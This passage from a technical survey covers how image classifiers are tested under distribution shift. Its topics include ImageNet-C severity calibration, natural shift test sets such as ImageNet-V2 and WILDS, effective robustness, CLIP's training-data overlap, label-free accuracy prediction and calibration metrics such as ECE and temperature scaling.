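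The later figures from Yang and colleagues are more encouraging. In their table, AugMix, Mixup and the modern training of ResNet-50 all improve mCE by more on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. Only TrivialAugment shows the expected loss. Their own method looks more specialized to ImageNet-C. It identifies the parts of a network that respond most steadily to corrupted pictures and replaces the other parts with flipped and rearranged copies of the steady ones. On a standard ResNet-50, this lowers mCE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C and by 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar. Added to AugMix, it lowers mCE by 4.7 points on ImageNet-C but raises it by 0.6 on ImageNet-C-bar.

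ImageNet-C-bar is itself a small sample of corruptions. Mintun and colleagues calculate that without two of its ten types, the errors for AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would be 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for standard training. They recommend splitting corruptions like any other data, using some to choose settings and different-looking ones for the final test. The four extra corruptions in ImageNet-C don't suit such a split because they look too much like the original 15. Speckle noise, for example, closely resembles shot noise.

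The millions of web pictures used to train large networks surely include blurred, foggy and badly compressed photographs, so we can't assume that training excluded the test corruptions. A low error is still useful to someone who expects blur and fog, but it is weaker evidence that the network would work well on images with a fault that is rare on the web.

### What a severity level means

Severity 3 of one corruption can be far milder than severity 3 of another. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured this by running the ImageNet-C programs on 5,000 photographs from COCO, an object-detection dataset. They compared each distorted picture with its original using three measures of image quality. The table shows LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from the two pictures. Higher values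 mean a bigger difference.

| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Fog | 0.206 | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.404 |
| Pixelation | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.227 | 0.295 | 0.340 |
| Zoom blur | 0.395 | 0.444 | 0.431 | 0.458 | 0.449 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

The lightest Gaussian noise changes a picture about as much as the heaviest pixelation. Zoom blur hardly gets stronger after level 2, and elastic distortion is much milder at level 3 than at level 2. Corruption names are no more reliable than level numbers as a guide to strength, because "Gaussian blur" at a given level differs in strength between ImageNet-C and datasets built for image quality research.

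This is a minor problem for mCE, which sums each classifier's errors over the same five levels. It matters when a paper plots accuracy against severity, tests only one level, or says that a network withstands corruption "up to level 3".

The obvious fix is to set the severity levels by measured distortion. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) did this in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* for the corruptions used to create ImageNet-3DCC. Where a corruption has a counterpart in ImageNet-C, such as motion blur, they adjusted it until both versions had the same average SSIM, which measures how well an altered image preserves the original's structure.

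Matching two kinds of motion blur in this way seems reasonable, but matching unlike corruptions is riskier because the measures disagree. In Becker and colleagues' data, the lightest fog changes an image more than the heaviest Gaussian noise according to SSIM, but far less according to LPIPS. Becker and colleagues keep the original levels, publish all three measurements next to them, and warn that none of these metrics measures how hard a picture is to recognize.

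### Compressed and unrecognizable pictures

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every ImageNet-C picture as a lightly compressed JPEG. A test of Gaussian noise is therefore also a mild test of compression, which tends to alter fine detail such as noise. Mintun and colleagues found that saving compressed files can affect the results, so they corrupted each picture in memory and passed it straight to the network. Downloading ImageNet-C gives a slightly different test from running the corruption programs afresh, so researchers should report which version they used.

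The strongest corruptions may remove the information needed to label an image. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the range as running from "negligible to pulverizing". If thick fog completely hides a dog, a classifier can't fairly be expected to answer "dog", and a wrong answer isn't evidence of a flaw in the classifier. DINOv3 labels at least 80% of the corrupted images correctly, so at most about a fifth can be unrecognizable, leaving aside lucky guesses. Most of the errors made by weaker networks are therefore on images that still contain enough information.

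In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) calibrated ten image corruptions so that accuracy stays above chance at the highest severity. They tested three classifiers that use a CLIP network to recognize human-readable concepts, such as parts of a bird, and then choose a class from these. At the highest severity, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70–76% to 5–54%, depending on the classifier and the corruption, and Gaussian noise reduced it the most.

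Chance is 0.1% with a thousand classes, so this calibration prevents a complete collapse in accuracy but doesn't guarantee that a person could recognize the pictures. Zimmerli and colleagues tested human recognition directly for one of their other alterations, a pattern of coloured shapes laid over the picture. Six people sorted these pictures into ten classes and were more than 93% correct even with the strongest pattern. The same test on a sample of each corruption and severity would show whether people can recognize the pictures in ImageNet-C.

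### Do the corruptions resemble real faults?

ImageNet-C treats a photograph as a flat surface. Its motion blur smears a distant hill as much as a nearby fence, although a moving camera blurs near objects more. Its fog comes from a random pattern that ignores distance. Kar and colleagues use the standard optical model of fog instead, in which the share of an object's light that reaches the camera is

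$$t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ is the thickness of the fog. With $\beta = 0.02$ per metre, a dog 10 metres away keeps 82% of its light and a house 100 metres away keeps 14%.

Their set has 20 corruptions, most of which use the shape of the scene. For example, to imitate a lens focused on a near object, the program divides the photograph into layers by distance, blurs each layer according to its distance from the focus, and recombines them. Ordinary photographs don't record distances, so for ImageNet the researchers estimate them with another network. Corruptions that need a full three-dimensional model, such as moving the camera until a plant hides the fridge, can't be applied to ImageNet.

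The added realism has so far made little difference to the ranking of ImageNet classifiers. In the table from Yang and colleagues, the networks and training methods rank in exactly the same order on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC. The order changes on ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions aren't meant to be realistic. Kar and colleagues ran most of their tests on networks that estimate depth and surface angles, where the geometry of the scene probably matters more.

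Some tests also simulate faults inside the camera. Six of the ten corruptions in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* imitate sensor failures, such as dead pixels. Becker and colleagues include 16 camera and system failures, along with the ImageNet-C programs and 24 distortions from research on image quality. In their tests of object detectors, the camera and system failures sometimes caused abrupt breakdowns that the usual corruptions don't reproduce. A network that performs well on blurred and noisy images may therefore still fail when a cable or chip is faulty. These failures are also simulated, and checking how realistic they are would require pictures from faulty cameras.

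Mintun and colleagues cite two studies from 2020 that reached opposite conclusions about whether gains on artificial corruptions carry over to real ones. They suggest that the gains carry over when the artificial and real corruptions look alike, and that the two studies may have differed in how similar their corruptions were. Mintun and colleagues' distance measure could test this idea, but they didn't apply it to real corruptions.

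How often each fault occurs also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by its real-world frequency, but mCE counts frosted glass as much as poor focus. Some corruptions may never occur in a given setting, such as snow in front of a warehouse camera. DeepBench, the tool behind *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, uses a language model to pick suitable corruptions and strengths from a list, based on a description of the intended use. This makes the test more relevant if the language model chooses well, and comparing its choices with a few hundred pictures from the actual camera would be a good way to check.

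## Testing on newly collected and restyled images

A classifier in use also receives pictures that aren't altered versions of clean ones, such as a cartoon of a dog or a photo of one from an odd angle. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if the test pictures are unmodified, and synthetic if researchers altered existing pictures, as in ImageNet-C, so a cartoon dog is a natural shift. Natural test sets take more work to build because someone has to find and label every picture. The way people choose the pictures can also change the result as much as the shift they want to study.

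### How the test sets are built

The table lists the most common sets, with sizes from *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The last three belong to WILDS, a collection of datasets based on practical uses.

| Test set | Pictures | What changes | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | Flickr photographs, chosen by ImageNet's own procedure | The round of collection | 10,000 | 1,000 |
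| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches and line drawings | Style | 50,889 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-R | Art, cartoons, toys, sculptures | Style | 30,000 | 200 |
| ImageNet-A | Web photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong | Difficulty for one network | 7,500 | 200 |
| iWildCam | Animals caught by automatic cameras | Camera location | 42,791 | 182 |
| FMoW | Satellite images | Year and region | 22,108 | 62 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue samples, with or without tumour | Hospital | 85,054 | 2 |

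ImageNet-V2 changes the least of these datasets, so it shows how much accuracy depends on the details of collection. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R keep the objects but remove most of their photographic texture. ImageNet-A contains labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so it doesn't isolate any one visual property. The outliers in ImageNet-O were also chosen using a ResNet-50's errors.

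Each WILDS dataset changes something a user could name in advance, such as the hospital or the camera, though other things change with it. A new hospital stains and scans its tissue differently, and a new wildlife camera has its own angle, lighting and background. In FMoW, the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the test images from 2016 to 2018. The score is the model's accuracy in the region of the world where it is least accurate.

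Some test sets include only some of the classes a classifier can predict, so a fair comparison uses its accuracy on ordinary images of those same classes. This can leave few classes to test. The classifiers in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) distinguish 100 ImageNet classes, of which only 15 appear in ImageNet-A and 19 in ImageNet-R.

### Collecting ImageNet a second time

By 2019, researchers had been tuning classifiers against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost ten years. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the resulting accuracy would hold on new images by building new test sets in the same way as the old ones.

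For CIFAR-10, the researchers took 2,000 new pictures from the original source, 80 Million Tiny Images, and two of the team labelled them. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for photographs from about the same years as the originals. They then showed paid online workers grids of 48 pictures and asked them to tick those that showed a given class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could match the selection frequencies of the new set to those of the old one. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 60% and 80%, for example, then four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from that range.

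Every classifier did worse on the new pictures.

| Classifier | Test | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet (best on the original) | ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| Random features (not a deep network) | CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 |
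| PyramidNet with AutoAugment (best) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |

The newest classifiers lost the least accuracy on the new test sets, and the classifiers ranked almost the same on the old and new sets. This is evidence against overfitting to the old test images as the cause of the drop, because the newest classifiers had benefited most from tuning to those images and so should have lost the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the original test went with 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet set and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 set. However, Recht and colleagues note that they can't rule out overfitting that lowers every classifier's accuracy by the same amount.

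The best classifiers' smaller drops in accuracy don't necessarily mean that they handle new pictures better. On CIFAR-10, the best network's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the random features less than doubled.

Recht and colleagues suspected that their pictures were harder than the originals. To test this, they built two more versions of the ImageNet set from the same candidates. When they used only pictures that at least 70% of workers had ticked, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. With the ten most-ticked pictures in each class, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set. All three versions have correct labels, yet the choice between them changes accuracy by about 14 points, which is roughly the gap between the best and worst of the tested convolutional networks that were more accurate than AlexNet.

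### A bias in the matching

This was puzzling because the main version was supposed to match the original in selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it didn't. They give an analogy with two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the few fair coins that landed heads each time. These have the same record as the coins that always land heads, but about half of them will land tails on the next flip.

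Ten workers' ticks are a noisy measure of a picture's quality. Suppose a Flickr candidate and an original ImageNet picture both get eight ticks out of ten. The Flickr pool contains many poor pictures, so the candidate may well be a mediocre one that got eight ticks by chance. ImageNet's makers had already filtered out most of the poor pictures, so the original's score is more likely to be accurate.

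In a simplified model, the new set is a mixture of the distribution the researchers wanted and the unfiltered Flickr pool:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\;p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of workers per picture, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the spread of quality in the pool. With $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and ten workers, 29% of the mixture is unfiltered Flickr pictures. More workers would shrink this share but never remove it. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per picture, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as the model predicts.

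They also had 40 new workers look at each picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, whereas ImageNet-V2 had been slightly ahead in the first measurement. They then estimated what accuracy would be if ImageNet-V2 had the same true selection frequencies as the original. Using the 40-worker figures directly cut the accuracy gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. A standard correction for the remaining noise cut it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the true frequencies cut it to 3.6 (±1.5). So roughly two thirds of the drop came from the selection of harder pictures.

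The correction doesn't apply to the CIFAR-10 result, because that set involved no matching by selection frequency. It also doesn't rule out a weakness in the networks. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were about equally accurate on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. A hurried worker can be less likely to select a picture that a careful person would still recognise, and networks, unlike careful people, seem to lose accuracy on such pictures.

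### Effective robustness

Like a low mCE, a high score on a natural test set may mean only that a network is accurate in general. Relative mCE corrects for this by subtracting each network's own clean error, while Taori and colleagues compare a network with others of equal ordinary accuracy. They fit a trend $\beta$ to networks with standard training, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of ordinary accuracy. A network's effective robustness is its distance above the trend:

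$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\right)$$

The straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2 will do for an example:

$$\beta(x) = 1.11\,x - 20.2$$

A network with an ordinary accuracy of 80% should get 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNet-V2. If it gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

Suppose a network on the trend, with 76% ordinary and 64.2% shifted accuracy, goes through some special training and ends up with 70% and 60%. The trend predicts 57.5% shifted accuracy for a network with 70% ordinary accuracy, so its effective robustness is 2.5 points, slightly better than in the first example. But the training lowered its shifted accuracy by 4.2 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in shifted accuracy relative robustness, and they recommend a training method only if both effective and relative robustness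 are positive.

On a test that takes the worst of about 20 neighbouring video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but their relative robustness, calculated for ResNet-50s, averaged −8.5 points.

Some papers divide shifted accuracy by ordinary accuracy instead. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* also calls this ratio "effective robustness", and notes that the term has another meaning. Zimmerli and colleagues report 1 minus the same kind of ratio as a failure rate for test sets without matching originals. Ratios favour more accurate networks. For example, networks on the line described above with ordinary accuracies of 60% and 80% have ratios of 0.77 and 0.86, although neither has any effective robustness in the earlier sense.

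Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks, 86 of which had a feature meant to make them robust. On ImageNet-V2, almost none of these features helped. The main exceptions were networks trained on much more data, and even they gained little. The best was 2.1 points above the trend, and one trained on 300 million pictures was slightly below it. Effective robustness on corrupted pictures correlated only weakly with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (0.24).

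On ImageNet-R, however, where the images differ in style, a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two of the augmentations that help on ImageNet-C, was 11.2 points above the trend. The best network with extra training data was 29.1 points above it. Distorting the training pictures probably makes a network rely less on fine texture, which helps with cartoons but not with another set of Flickr photographs.

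### Why accuracy falls on a line

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of the trend. Each picture has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, and the classifier is more likely to be right when its skill exceeds the difficulty. If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean $\mu_1$ and standard deviation $\sigma_1$ in the old set, and $\mu_2$ and $\sigma_2$ in the new one, then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + v, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}$$

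The function $\Phi^{-1}$ (the probit) stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Researchers usually fit the trend on this scale or a similar one, partly because a straight line through the raw accuracies gives impossible values. The line above, for example, predicts a negative accuracy for any network below 18%.

Suppose both sets vary equally in difficulty, so $u = 1$, and the new pictures are harder by $v = -0.4$. A classifier with 95% accuracy then falls to 89%, and one with 80% falls to 67%. The better classifier loses less than half as many points, even though the shift made every picture harder by the same amount for both. This effect alone may explain the steep slope on CIFAR-10.

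The model assumes that the same pictures are hard for all classifiers. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori et al., 2021) tested how far the pattern extends, using more than 3,000 trained models. The fit, measured by $R^2$, the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, 0.995 for the new CIFAR-10 set and 0.984 for FMoW's satellite images. On CIFAR-10, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Training longer or on more pictures from the same source moved a classifier along the line but not off it.

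Where the linear trend between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under new conditions holds, the classifier with the best ordinary accuracy is nearly always the best choice for the new conditions too. The trend doesn't hold on Camelyon17, where classifiers with 95% accuracy at the hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each classifier's results over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, although strong augmentation reduced it.

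One possible reason is that tissue samples from the same slide look alike, so a large test set contains fewer independent examples than it seems to. When Miller and colleagues imitated this on CIFAR-10 by filling the test set with altered copies of a few pictures, the spread also grew.

The linear trend can also fail under simple synthetic shifts such as added noise. Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44, which rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated clouds and other faults to satellite images. By the third level of severity, a model's rank on clean images was a poor predictor of its rank on altered ones.

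Plotting networks' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ImageNet gives a bent line. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate networks, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The line bends because the ImageNet-A images were selected from those that one network misclassified, and ImageNet-O has the same bias.

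Pretraining on other data can move a classifier to a different trend line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a separate trend on iWildCam but stayed on the usual one for FMoW. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of camera angles helps with wildlife cameras in new places but is of little use for satellite images, which are always taken from directly overhead.

### Sketches in the training data

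ImageNet-Sketch tests ImageNet-trained networks on an unfamiliar style, because ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. CLIP networks, however, learn from web pictures, which include many drawings. They do far better on sketches and other renditions than ImageNet-trained networks of similar accuracy. This may be because they generalise better or because they trained on similar pictures. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), the advantage comes mainly from the choice of training data, and the size of the training set, the captions and the loss function explain little or none of it.

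In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first looked for near-duplicates of test images in training data. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, a public collection for training networks like CLIP, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those with no similar image in LAION-400M.

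They then removed 8.3 million of the 201 million training pictures, all those closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet training picture was, and trained a new network on the rest. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. Judging by the ImageNet trend, a network with the first one's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images would score only about 14% on the sketches, so near-copies explain a small part of CLIP's lead.

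However, removing near-copies of a sketched dog still leaves thousands of sketched cats and chairs, from which a network can learn what sketches look like. To remove the style itself, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) labelled 19,000 LAION pictures as photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and used most of them to train classifiers that sorted the rest of the collection. At least 7.9% of the collection were renditions, and the version without near-copies still contained about 11 million of them.

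The researchers then trained CLIP networks on sets of 57 million pictures each. The table shows average accuracy on five photograph test sets and seven rendition test sets, after the researchers removed pictures in the wrong style from each.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
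| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half. The strict filter for photographs also removed many ambiguous pictures, but this probably contributed little to the loss, since adding only renditions restored the accuracy (last row). The relative loss was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million pictures, so larger collections of photographs probably wouldn't close the gap.

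The two studies are compatible because CLIP needs to have learned from drawings, but not from the particular drawing it is classifying. As with blur and fog, high accuracy on a familiar style is weak evidence of accuracy on an unfamiliar one. The network trained only on photographs kept all of CLIP's effective robustness on new photographs, including ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, so this explanation applies only to changes in style.

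Researchers still use ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R as out-of-distribution tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) lists both that way, although the label fits a network trained on ImageNet much better than it fits CLIP.

Models trained on web-scale data also perform worse under natural shifts. In *OODBench* (2026), ten leading vision-language models all did significantly worse on shifted driving scenes than on ordinary ones. The benchmark uses a scoring model to select the shifted images, so some of the drop may come from selecting harder images, as with ImageNet-A.

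### Predicting accuracy without labels

A hospital that installs a classifier has new images from the first day, but no labels for them. Several methods are designed to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled images alone. Yu and colleagues compared ten of these methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models.

One of the simplest methods for predicting accuracy on new pictures, average thresholded confidence (ATC), starts from labelled ordinary pictures. If the classifier gets 80% of them right, ATC finds the confidence level that 80% of them exceed. If only 62% of the new pictures exceed that level, the predicted accuracy is 62%. The agreement method counts how often pairs of networks give the same answer. Agreement on new pictures often has a straight-line relationship with agreement on ordinary ones, similar to the one for accuracy. Neighbourhood invariance checks whether the answer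 stays the same when a picture is slightly altered. COTT compares the predicted labels on the new pictures with the true mix of labels on ordinary ones.

The score is the rank correlation between predicted and true accuracy across networks, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation. The table shows the four best methods overall.

| Test set | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT |
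|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| FMoW | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| iWildCam | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |

The near-perfect results on ImageNet-V2 are of limited use because ordinary accuracy already ranks networks almost perfectly there. Ordinary accuracy isn't among the ten methods in the table, so we can't tell whether any of them improves on it. ImageNet-A is probably hard to predict partly because many of the weaker networks score close to chance on it, so their order is largely random.

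A prediction would be most useful on Camelyon17, where ordinary accuracy doesn't predict accuracy under shift, but the agreement method tended to rank the worse networks higher there. Two of the other six methods reached correlations of 0.75 and 0.80, but nobody could have known in advance which to trust. Labelling a few hundred samples from different slides would be safer. With 400 independent samples, the margin of error is at most about five points, which is small compared with a range of 50% to 95%.

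Rank correlation also doesn't measure how close the predictions are to the true values. A method that overestimates every network by 20 points can still get a perfect score. Such a method is useful for choosing between networks, but not for deciding whether any of them is good enough to use.

The worst results came from tests on groups that are rare in the training data. In CelebA, a collection of portraits, most blond people are women. Networks trained to recognise blond hair learn to use sex as a clue, and Yu and colleagues note that these networks tend to label blond men as not blond with high confidence. None of the ten methods reached a correlation of 0.7 on blond men.

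## Whether confidence stays accurate under shift

A classifier that makes more mistakes in fog can still be useful if its confidence falls along with its accuracy, because users can then tell which answers to check. Testers can measure whether confidence tracks accuracy on the same labelled pictures they use to test accuracy.

### Calibration error

Confidence rarely takes exactly the same value twice, so testers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence. If bin $B_b$ holds $|B_b|$ of the $N$ predictions, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

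$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\right|$$

where acc is the share of correct predictions in the bin and conf is their average confidence. Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with a confidence of 0.95, of which 80% are correct, and 40 with a confidence of 0.65, of which 60% are correct. The gaps are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

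The root mean square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{N}\left(\text{acc}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\right)^2}$$

In the example it is 0.12. Neither number shows whether the classifier is overconfident or underconfident, so Lehmann and colleagues also report average confidence minus average accuracy. Here that is 0.83 − 0.72 = 0.11, which equals the ECE because the classifier is overconfident in both bins.

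The choice of bins can greatly change the expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a classifier makes half its predictions with a confidence of 0.9 and half with 0.7, and 80% of each half are correct. If all the predictions go into one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.8, so the ECE is 0 because the overconfidence in one half cancels out the underconfidence in the other. If each half has its own bin, both bins have a gap of 0.10 between confidence and accuracy, so the ECE is 0.10.

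Narrow bins have a different problem, because each holds few predictions. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, their measured accuracy will miss 80% by about three points on average through chance alone, and every miss adds to the ECE. ECE figures are therefore comparable only if the bins and test set sizes are similar. Lehmann and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width, while Hendrycks and colleagues put about 100 predictions in each bin and let the widths vary.

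Even with ideal bins, a classifier can get a perfect ECE while ignoring the images. If it gives each of CIFAR-10's ten classes a probability of 10% every time, 10% of its answers will be right, which matches its confidence. The same is true for any dataset if the classifier always gives each class a probability equal to its frequency. Such a classifier is calibrated but useless, because its confidence is the same for easy and hard images.

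### Scores that reward useful predictions

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score avoid this problem. Both compare the probabilities $p_c$ for a picture with its correct class $y$, and testers average them over all pictures:

$$\text{NLL} = -\log p_y, \qquad \text{Brier} = \sum_c \left(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]\right)^2$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[c=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The NLL is the cross-entropy loss from training, measured on test pictures. Lower is better for both the NLL and the Brier score. If a network gives a picture 84% for dog and 11% for cat, and the picture shows a dog, the NLL is 0.17 and the Brier score is 0.04. If it shows a cat, the scores are 2.17 and 1.49.

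Both are proper scoring rules, so a network gets the best average score by stating the true probabilities. Suppose 80% of the pictures that look a certain way show dogs and 20% show cats. A network that gives dog a probability of 80% gets an average Brier score of 0.32. The score is 0.37 if it gives dog 95% and 0.50 if it gives dog 50%.

ECE and RMS calibration error are not proper scoring rules. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this flaw in ECE to its use of absolute differences, but RMS calibration error squares the differences and has the same flaw. A classifier that always predicts the class frequencies gets an error of 0 on both metrics, yet on CIFAR-10 its Brier score of 0.90 and NLL of 2.30 are very poor.

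The two proper scores treat confident mistakes differently. A network that gives the correct class 0.01% gets an NLL of 9.2 for that picture, so a handful of pictures can dominate the average. The Brier score for one picture can't exceed 2. It also splits into three parts, as Ovadia and colleagues explain:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution} + \text{reliability}$$

The uncertainty term of the Brier score depends only on how common the classes are. Resolution measures how far the predictions usefully depart from those frequencies, and reliability measures miscalibration. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every class 10% has an uncertainty of 0.90 and zero resolution and reliability. Because the score combines all three terms, a lower Brier score may come from better accuracy with no change in calibration, so studies of shift usually report ECE alongside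 it.

### Temperature scaling and its assumption

Temperature scaling is the standard way to correct a trained network's confidence. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature $T$, before the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The engineer picks the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out labelled pictures. With $T = 2$, the top probability for the dog photograph falls from 84% to 49%, and the probability for cat rises from 11% to 18%. Accuracy doesn't change because the classes stay in the same order.

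Temperature scaling relies on future pictures resembling the held-out ones. Suppose a two-class network is right on 90% of the clean pictures to which it gives 90% confidence, but on only 70% of the blurred pictures with that confidence. Lowering its confidence on those blurred pictures to 70% would take a temperature 2.6 times as high, but the clean pictures used to fit $T$ don't show that a higher value is needed.

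Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, stresses that calibration is defined for one particular distribution of data. Even a change in how common the classes are can break it. Moreo's example is a classifier for lung X-rays during a pandemic. Suppose 10% of the patients in the training data had pneumonia, and the classifier gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing it. If pneumonia rises to 50% of patients, the correct figure for the same X-ray is 90%, so the shift makes the classifier underconfident in this case.

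Moreo also proves that three tasks are equivalent under shift: calibrating a classifier, estimating how common each class is in unlabelled data, and predicting accuracy without labels. A perfect method for one would solve the other two. For example, a calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so calibrating it also gives a prediction of its accuracy. So no general method can calibrate confidence on unlabelled new data more reliably than other methods can predict accuracy there, and those predictions were poor on Camelyon17's tissue samples.

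An engineer can still prepare for likely shifts. In *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021) corrupt the held-out pictures at several strengths and fit a separate temperature to each version. When unlabelled new pictures arrive, they use the temperature from the version on which the network's average confidence is closest to that on the new pictures. In one example, the new pictures were elastically distorted ImageNet photographs, and the closest match was a pixelated version, whose temperature also gave the lowest calibration error. Salvador and colleagues found that fitting a single temperature to all the corrupted versions together worked about as well and was simpler.

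The matching relies on two sets with similar average confidence also having similar accuracy. This is plausible for many kinds of blur and noise, but it fails when a shift makes the network wrong without lowering its confidence, as when portrait classifiers confidently label blond men as not blond.

### Seven methods on corrupted pictures

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They tested a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, altering each test set with 16 types of corruption, each at five severities. They compared plain softmax and temperature scaling with several methods that average many predictions.

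The ensemble averages the probabilities from ten separately trained networks, which differ only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. Dropout uses one network, switches off random parts of it for each prediction, and averages 128 predictions. Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, then averages predictions from random draws of the weights. Dropout and variational inference also have versions that need less computation because they add randomness only at the last layer.

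The table gives the ECE over the 80 altered versions. A quarter of them were worse than the upper quartile.

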